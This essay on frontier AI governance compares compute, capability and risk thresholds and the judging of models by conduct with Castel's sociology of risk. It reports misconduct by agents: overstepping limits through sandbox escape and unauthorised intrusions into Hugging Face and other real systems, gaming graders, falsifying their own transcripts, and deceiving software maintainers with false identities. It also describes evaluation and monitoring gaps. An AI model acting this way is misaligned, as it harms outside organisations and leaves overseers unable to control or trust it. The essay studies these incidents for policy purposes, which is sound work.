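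The standard test scores were less convincing because Astra may have remembered some of the answers. It scored 100 per cent on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about.

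Irregular's results were evidence of a large increase in ability, but not of everything in the definition of Critical. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. It also completed 9 of 10 attacks on the benchmark where GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

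OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A major browser and an operating system are strong examples, but someone still had to decide whether the evidence amounted to "many". OpenAI's framework allows for this by combining test results with "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Waiting for more examples would have carried its own risk, and the designation seems reasonable, but it was based partly on expert opinion.

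### How an ability differs from dangerousness

Castel's psychiatrists had no safe way to test a claim that a patient was dangerous. Evaluators can let a model carry out the feared act against a laboratory copy of the target software, then reset everything and try again. They can also test identical copies of the model under different conditions. A capability claim is therefore more like the claim that a glass is fragile, which can be tested by breaking many glasses of the same kind.

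Such tests show only what a model is able to do. Evaluators still have to predict whether anyone will misuse that ability, whether the safeguards will stop them, and whether the model might attack something on its own. The model's conduct is especially hard to predict from tests, because models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

Among the methods used to assess people, OpenAI's capability classification most closely resembles structured professional judgement, because it also combines a fixed list of tests with experts' judgement of the particular case. It isn't a statistical risk factor, since nobody has shown that a certain share of High models go on to cause severe harm. Unlike a psychologist's conclusion about a single person, OpenAI's conclusion about Astra covers every copy, whoever is using it and for whatever purpose.

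### Where the pass marks come from

OpenAI also treated Astra as High in biology, but only as a precaution. It ran four tests of whether the model could solve laboratory problems, and based the pass marks on how human experts did. For three tests, it used the score of an expert who did better than about 80 per cent of the group. For the fourth, which tested tacit knowledge (practical know-how that specialists seldom write down), it used the answers that experts most often gave.

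| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer so that a model trained to refuse dangerous questions does not appear less capable than it is. Astra passed the tacit knowledge test only because of this rule. Its scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. The rule is generous, but the result was probably not misleading, since Astra correctly answered 86 per cent of the 44 questions it did not refuse. At that rate it would have passed anyway, unless the questions it refused were much harder.

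These pass marks show how the model compares with experts, but they don't measure how much danger it creates. The High threshold depends on whether a novice could make a known biological threat with the model's help, which no expert's score on a troubleshooting test can establish. Some of the expert groups were also small, with 12 people setting the standard for the unpublished procedures and 19 for the published ones.

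OpenAI had even less information to guide its tests for the Critical level in biology. It introduced three new tests and kept one old one. All four involve predicting experimental results, such as how well a virus enters cells. OpenAI calls the pass marks preliminary and set them partly by asking 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four tests, usually by a wide margin, so a modest change in the marks would probably not have altered the result. It came closest when predicting whether modified viruses would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600.

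The tests do not last long. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired two of the three cybersecurity tests it had used in February to classify GPT-5.3-Codex, because its newest models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. It was also considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table. It retired an older biology test partly because some early versions of the model had inferred from the name of a hidden setting how many correct answers each question had.

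Replacing outdated tests is sensible, but it makes the tests very hard to validate. Criminologists could follow thousands of offenders scored on the same scale. If a developer changes its tests every few months, hardly any models will have comparable scores, even if researchers eventually have harms to compare those scores with.

### What novices do with a capable model

How closely a test resembles the harm it is meant to predict varies by field. In cybersecurity, a model can carry out much of an attack itself, so evaluators can watch it do nearly what they fear. In biology, unless machines can do the laboratory work, it falls to a person, who may fail even with good advice.

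Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in a randomised trial with 153 novices, some of whom had help from mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core laboratory task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people compared with five.

This trial is better evidence about novices than examination questions are, because the researchers watched people do the work. It suggests that the models of the time did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. Axios reported that OpenAI had rated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, High in biology. The trial gives some reason to think that such precautions came early.

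But so few people finished the task that, even if AI help had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have missed the difference more often than not. The trial also cannot show what novices could do with the models of late 2026. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies might change its classification of Astra. Until then, it is treating high scores on written tests as a reason for caution about what people might do in a laboratory.

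### Thresholds for the likelihood and size of harm

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a more direct method in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold states how likely a harm of a given size may be before a company must act. In British nuclear regulation, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely.

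A capability threshold leaves out much of what determines how much harm a model does, including how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared. Koessler and her colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict. It could also make them too lenient, if more people are trying to do harm than the company expects.

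Under this method, a company setting a capability threshold would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then trace the steps by which a model might contribute to a disaster and work out the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. In an invented example, society accepts a one in 10,000 chance each year that a model leads to a successful biological attack. Each year, 200 people would attempt one, the model raises each person's chance of success by 9 in 100,000, and safeguards stop 95 per cent of them from getting its help.

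Added risk per year = 200 × 0.00009 × 0.05 = 0.0009

That is nine times the acceptable level, so the company would need better safeguards. If only 20 people a year would make the attempt, the risk would be 0.00009, just under the limit, and the same model could go ahead with no change in its abilities.

The calculation also shows why Koessler and her colleagues would not yet rely on risk thresholds alone. Nobody knows whether the right number is 20 or 200, and the other figures are just as uncertain, so a company that wants to release its model can choose optimistic ones. An ability is easier to check than a risk estimate because evaluators can test for it directly. Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions about particular models. They would give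 risk thresholds a larger role if estimates of risk improve.

Setting a limit on acceptable risk has advantages even while the risk estimates are poor. A company that sets the limit before it has a model to sell will find it harder to decide later that the model's risk was acceptable all along. It can also compare different kinds of danger. OpenAI uses the word High for both cybersecurity and biology, but its framework gives no probabilities, so a High model in one field might be far more likely to cause severe harm than a High model in the other.

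Choosing the acceptable level would remain a moral and political decision, because somebody has to weigh possible deaths against the model's benefits and the cost of safeguards. The specialists Schuett and colleagues surveyed broadly agreed that developers should justify their thresholds, but did not agree on how to justify any particular one.

Risk thresholds depend on explicit probabilities, so they would bring AI governance closer to Castel's management of risk than compute limits or capability tests do. Companies would still lack the counts of past harm needed to check those probabilities.

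## Judging a particular system by what it has done

Since the summer of 2026, AI companies have had detailed records of models acting without authorisation, including breaking into the computers of outside organisations. These records allow a third method of selection, which is to judge a system by its conduct. A model's conduct shows whether it breaks into networks without being told to, whereas a capability evaluation shows only whether it can do so when evaluators tell it to.

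Conduct depends on the setting as well as the model. In the 2026 cases, the models worked as agents: software let them run programs and take many steps without a person directing each one. An agent's actions depended partly on its instructions, network connections and safeguards. Categories based on a model's compute or capability don't include these factors.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had broken into its servers. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face did not know which model powered the agents. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

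OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the intrusion to an internal test in which agents had to exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without general internet access. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software, and agents found ways to use it to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data.

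Two staff members of METR, an organisation that studies what AI agents can do, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

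The instructions told agents to use one particular flaw in each task. Many tasks could not be solved that way, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to fool the program that marked their answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the marking worked. Many agents noted in their recorded reasoning that the attack was out of scope but took part anyway, and a few declined.

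OpenAI was already treating its new models as potentially High in cybersecurity under its capability categories, so it had reason to expect that its agents could break into a network. Classifying the research model by compute would have added little, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither classification covered the facts that mattered most in July. OpenAI had left out safeguards that it applies to its public products, agents could get out of the sandbox through the shared service, and none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

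The research model also fell largely outside OpenAI's process for complying with the law. Under OpenAI's document on Californian and European rules, that process applies to released models and only "in some cases" to models in internal use.

OpenAI had missed an earlier warning in an agent's conduct. In late May, one of the company's teams saw the agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a breakdown of the shared service in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and allowed the tests to resume.

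### Tests connected to the internet

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. They were not told which systems they were allowed to attack.

The models reacted differently. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after working out that the target was real. Anthropic considers that model roughly as capable as Mythos 5, so classifying models by capability would have put the two in the same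 category.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of its own in July. It found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents created false identities and tried to deceive people who maintain shared software.

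AISI had deliberately connected these agents to the internet and switched off the classifiers, separate programs that detect and block requests or actions related to cyberattacks. The programmer Simon Willison called the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. He is right that the setting made the attacks possible, but the model seems to have mattered too, because chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between two models in the same evaluation.

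### Running the same model again

Engineers can come close to returning a model to the moment before it acted, changing one circumstance and seeing whether it still acts the same way. Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the incidents, sometimes after editing the evidence available to them. A psychiatrist could not return Henriette Cornier to the hour before the killing to run such a test.

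The research model decided to stop the attack, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic restarted it. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 kept going when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous.

These experiments changed Anthropic's verdict and showed that a single transcript can mislead an assessor, much as a single interview can. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' recorded reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that they had acted recklessly.

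AISI compared models by running each one repeatedly through a simulation in which an agent could attack software outside the scope of its task. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again without classifiers. The feared act was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

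Castel's psychiatrists could only impute dangerousness to a patient. Running an AI model repeatedly replaces such a guess with a measured frequency. This frequency also differs from a risk score. The prisoner Sue's 30 per cent came from what other people with her score had done, but AISI's 29.2 per cent comes from Astra itself, so nobody has to assume that Astra resembles other models. Castel did not allow for such a statistic about one particular case when he contrasted individuals with populations.

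The number of runs limits the precision of such a figure. AISI's two percentages would match 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With samples of that size, Astra's true rate could plausibly lie between 18 and 43 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's between 2 and 17 per cent. A model with no attacks in 48 runs could still attack about 6 per cent of the time.

Runs also have to be independent of one another. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part in the attack. But the agents were reading one another's messages, so this is closer to one observation of a group than to 533 observations of a model.

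### How the setting changes the frequency

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order from AISI's. Gooding presents both sets of results in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation: runs with a completed attack outside the task's scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's test: runs in which the model went beyond its authorised target | 48% | 0% |
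| OpenAI's simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks: flags for serious misconduct | 73 | 34 |

All these results could be correct. Astra may respect a stated limit better in the situations OpenAI tested but complete an elaborate attack more often in the situation AISI built, because it is more capable. A regulator who had seen only one of the tests would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which model behaves better. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated its report on the model to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

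The results for GPT-5.6 Sol alone vary widely. It went out of bounds in 3 per cent of runs in AISI's July incident, 6.3 per cent in the later simulation and 48 per cent in OpenAI's test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives another AISI figure, 12.6 per cent, for attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The four figures measure different things, so none of them is the model's general rate of misconduct.

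Seemingly minor details of a test can also affect the result. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A person who said no might have lowered the rate. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure during the July test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product.

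AISI's main reservation about its September result is that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Anthropic ran into the same problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30 per cent, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In a real network they might have held back, or they might have called it simulated too and acted, as Mythos 5 had done.

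### The costs of waiting for conduct

In most of these cases someone was harmed before anyone had a record to judge. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misconduct this serious, because none had used an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly reports that Anthropic reviewed an earlier model for 24 hours before wider internal use, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. The institute concludes that monitoring and repeated authorisation should matter more than tests before release. These would catch misconduct sooner, but still only after it had begun.

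Searching for misconduct is also a large task. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of its four incidents. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further case as serious.

Investigators depend on the company for records and access to the model. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which shared over a thousand full transcripts but could redact non-public information from their report. They could not run the research model, so they could not repeat anything it had done. There was so much text that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The records were also partly unreliable, because in about 7 per cent of the transcripts agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their own actions, apparently as small experiments.

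The Decoder reports that METR thinks a fuller inquiry could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks. AISI's analysis of why Mythos 5 misbehaved came out on 23 October, almost three months after the incident, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the incident and the analysis.

Rare misconduct is expensive to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a model attacks in fewer than one run in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 separate runs without an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra in a later AISI test took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, and the result would apply only to one version of one model in one setting.

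Evaluators may not even know exactly which setting they have tested. In that later test, published in December, AISI kept the internet off this time and tested whether models could take over a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. But AISI admitted that a mistake in the set-up had given the models more access than it intended, as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. OpenAI also pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

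### Pausing training and shelving a model

After the July intrusion, OpenAI quarantined the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it checked how models from smaller runs behaved, then restarted it on 28 August.

These pauses affected models that had not led the attack. OpenAI had reason to suspect them because it had found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and similar training might produce similar conduct. The company also began to require monitoring of recorded reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or testing. This rule was based on the conduct of particular agents,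 but it applied to a whole category of models defined by capability. A risk factor can begin in the same way, although establishing one statistically would take more than one episode.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Press reports said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra. Capability alone cannot explain the decision, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month after finding that it met the Critical threshold. This is the clearest case of a company acting on a model's conduct before the model had harmed anyone outside the company.

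OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. TRT Haber reports that it came with stricter safeguards against high-risk help with cyberattacks. Those safeguards address misuse by people, which OpenAI treats as a separate danger from a model that takes unauthorised action.

### Safety cases

A system's conduct can also serve as evidence in a wider argument that it is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries and makes the developer responsible for the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

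For the test that led to the July intrusion, OpenAI could have argued that the agents were unable to attack outside systems, that they would not do so, or that isolation and monitoring would stop them if they tried. The first argument was already weak, and the company had not measured how agents behaved when they faced impossible tasks, so it would have had to rely on isolation and monitoring.

Writing the argument down might have made someone notice that nobody was monitoring the agents' recorded reasoning during this test. OpenAI believes, in hindsight, that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The argument that the sandbox would isolate the agents might well have passed review despite being wrong, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and nobody knew about the flaws that let the agents escape.

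In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make safety cases before large training runs. The judgement would then come at the point where compute thresholds already apply, before the model has any conduct to examine. The developer would have to rely on earlier models, smaller runs and the security of its own computers, much as OpenAI did in August before restarting its largest run. AISI's results show how uncertain that evidence can be, since the rate of completed attacks rose from zero to 6.3 per cent and then 29.2 per cent across three OpenAI models. The developer would need to test the new model's conduct during training and again before giving it tools or a network connection.

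## Who decides, and who is sorted

A safety case has no effect until somebody accepts or rejects it, and at present that person usually works for the company that wrote it. Castel thought practitioners were becoming subordinate to administrators. In AI, evaluators fill the practitioners' role, and they work either for the developers or for outside organisations. By late 2026, authority was divided roughly as follows.

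| | Sets the criteria | Runs tests | Has the data | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company evaluators | Help to write them | Yes | Yes | No, they advise |
| Company executives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | For their own assessments, within agreed limits | Some | What the company shows them | No |
| European Commission | Applies the AI Act and can amend its compute threshold | Can order its own | Can demand it | Not in advance, but can act against a model on the market |
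| US federal government | None that bind under the 2026 accord | On models that companies volunteer | What companies volunteer | Not under the accord |

### Inside the companies

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, evaluators run the tests, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees their decisions and, since 2024, has had the authority to delay a release. The evaluators have a good deal of influence because they help choose the tests and interpret the results, but they can only report a result, however alarming it is.

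Anthropic's evaluators once had more formal influence over development. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, so a finding that a model was too dangerous for the existing safeguards was supposed to trigger a pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge when it revised its safety framework in February, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

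One reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But no test of a model can show how far ahead its developer is. Executives have to judge that, so the revision moved part of the decision from evaluators to them. It also showed how weak the evaluators' position had been, because the company could rewrite the rule that gave their findings force.

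### Outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. His first proposal, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, was that every frontier company should give a team of "embedded" outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

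The companies then had to negotiate terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies wanted strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Both companies were understandably worried about trade secrets, but information about how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and evidence of how dangerous the model is.

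Anthropic's agreement with METR came fairly close to the promise. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's account of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval before it publishes.

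Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The examiners may do similar work, but they report to an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR reports to the public and to Anthropic, and neither is required to act on METR's findings.

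OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is to place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave confidential information out of its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

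Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will also select which staff Apollo can talk to, and that in many cases it approves the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, seems fair in concluding that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge but are welcome because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them in.

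Even with good access, outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, evaluators would learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

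Companies can also influence evaluators through money. Anthropic is directly paying Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with.

### Have the practitioners lost power?

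Castel's description of how managers gain power by controlling information fits these arrangements well. The company keeps the records, chooses who may examine them and decides what to do about the results. Patricia Paskov, who works on standards at an evaluation institute, described the evaluator's role similarly in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In her account, evaluations inform rounds of testing and repair, and the developer then decides whether to release the model.

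Castel's account of a decline does not fit, at least for outside evaluators. He was describing a profession that had once controlled what happened to its patients. METR and Apollo never controlled a model's release, and they have more access than they had a year earlier. They can also put pressure on a company by publishing, which a psychiatrist who sent a report to one of the French disability commissions could not normally do.

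Their position looks more like the early phases of Castel's older pattern, when practitioners were still seeking official approval for their own arrangements. METR published its own proposals in October, including private interviews with staff. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a future law. Castel's practitioners eventually felt that officials had betrayed them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi already doubts that audits will have much force unless somebody settles who decides whether a company's risk report is good enough.

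### What public officials can do

The American government has left most of these decisions to the companies. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevents them from hacking.
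2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of them.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. The accord gives the auditor no power over a release, so an auditor who finds a serious fault has to rely on the company's own directors to act, though they may well do so.

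A presidential order in June had set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the later accord as a move in the opposite direction, towards what Trump called "self-policing". Amodei had asked for much stricter oversight than either. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for compulsory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw a model, as aviation authorities can with aircraft.

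State officials can go to court once something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the intrusion at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The European Commission has had stronger powers in force since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can then call on the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

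An evaluator appointed by the Commission would therefore work for a body that can act on the findings against the company's wishes. At Anthropic, METR works for nobody with that power. But the Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before release, so the company still makes the first decision. The Act also mainly concerns models put on the European market. It is doubtful whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model that took the largest part in the Hugging Face attack.

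### From a few models to many users

Frontier developers are so few that officials could deal with each one separately. Each can send engineers to explain its model and lawyers to dispute a classification. Castel, however, was writing about populations too large to examine case by case. AI companies' users, who number in the hundreds of millions, are such a population.

Companies start sorting users when they decide that an ability is useful to most people and dangerous in the hands of a few. OpenAI introduced two ways of sorting users in early 2026 and described them in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* and *Our approach to age prediction*.

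| | Verified access for cybersecurity | Age prediction in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Signs of suspicious activity in a user's requests, and proof of identity | The account's age, the hours when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave |
| Decision | Software flags risky requests, and OpenAI gives verified users wider access | Software estimates whether the user is under 18, and OpenAI applies the stricter settings when it is unsure |
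| Consequence | OpenAI may send flagged requests to a less capable model | ChatGPT limits material such as graphic violence and sexual role play |
| Means of appeal | Verify one's identity, or report a mistaken flag | Confirm one's age, for instance with a selfie |

Of the AI measures, age prediction matches Castel's account most closely. It combines recorded facts that mean little separately, nobody meets the user, and an administrator decides in advance what happens to everyone on one side of a cutoff. It can apply to users who have not asked for anything harmful.

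GAMIN's criteria concerned what might later happen to a child, whereas the age model estimates a fact that is already true or false. An adult whom the model misclassifies can prove the mistake at once. But if 100 million adults used the service and the model wrongly placed 1 per cent of them under 18, a million people would have to send a photograph of themselves to get the ordinary product back. Teenagers misclassified as adults would have little reason to complain, so those mistakes would mostly stay hidden.

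Verified access works more like a licence. A person who has given a real name has more to lose by misusing a hacking tool, though proof of identity does not show what they intend to do with it. The flags that come before verification are closer to Castel's risk factors, because a researcher testing her own company's network may type nearly the same requests as a thief. OpenAI lets a business request access for its whole team, while an independent researcher has to apply alone.

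Anthropic sorts its customers by selling the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has stricter safeguards than Mythos 5.1, which goes to customers Anthropic has approved. Both have the same training compute, so a compute threshold cannot distinguish them, and neither can capability tests of the underlying model. What a customer can do with the model depends on Anthropic's opinion of the customer. The White House accord does not require a company to explain why it turned someone down or to hear an appeal.

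These measures fit Castel's claim that administrators send people along different paths according to their profiles, though the consequences are far smaller than being placed in an institution. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions only if they affect a person significantly. A filter on violent stories may not meet that test, but a security consultant who loses a tool she needs for her work would have a stronger case that the law applies.

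### Persons and products

Castel's complaint about risk factors was partly moral. When a social worker visited Julie's mother because of the mother's age and marital status, officials were treating her according to what had happened in other families. Even if the visit was kind and useful, the mother could reasonably object that officials had taken no interest in her until she met their criteria.

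No such objection applies to a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, unless the model has interests of its own, which nobody has established. It has no account of itself for officials to ignore. Its developer has interests, but the developer is a company that knew the threshold and chose how much compute to use. If the model turns out to be harmless, the company has lost some money on evaluations. On this view, a compute threshold could share every step of GAMIN's procedure without wronging anyone in the way GAMIN might have.

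This seems right about the act of classifying a model, but a classification also affects people, including those who run companies and those who use the models. California and New York apply many of their duties only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, but start-ups dispute that this spares them the costs of compliance, as Lawfare notes. Some users lost part of their access to GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI, as a precaution, classified it as High.

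Two people who look for flaws in hospital software can have different access to the same AI model. One might work for a large security firm that has obtained access for all its staff, while the other works alone in a country whose identity documents the model's provider does not accept. The model's classification contains no judgment of either person, but only the first can use the model fully. The second has a complaint about fairness, and hospitals that depend on her work may have one too.

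Unlike Julie's mother, she objects to how the rule distributes access, and the company could answer her by accepting more kinds of document or asking a professional body to vouch for its members. If the company had restricted her because her requests resembled a criminal's, she would also have Castel's complaint. Accepting more documents would not settle that complaint, because somebody would have to look at what she was doing and be able to lift the restriction.
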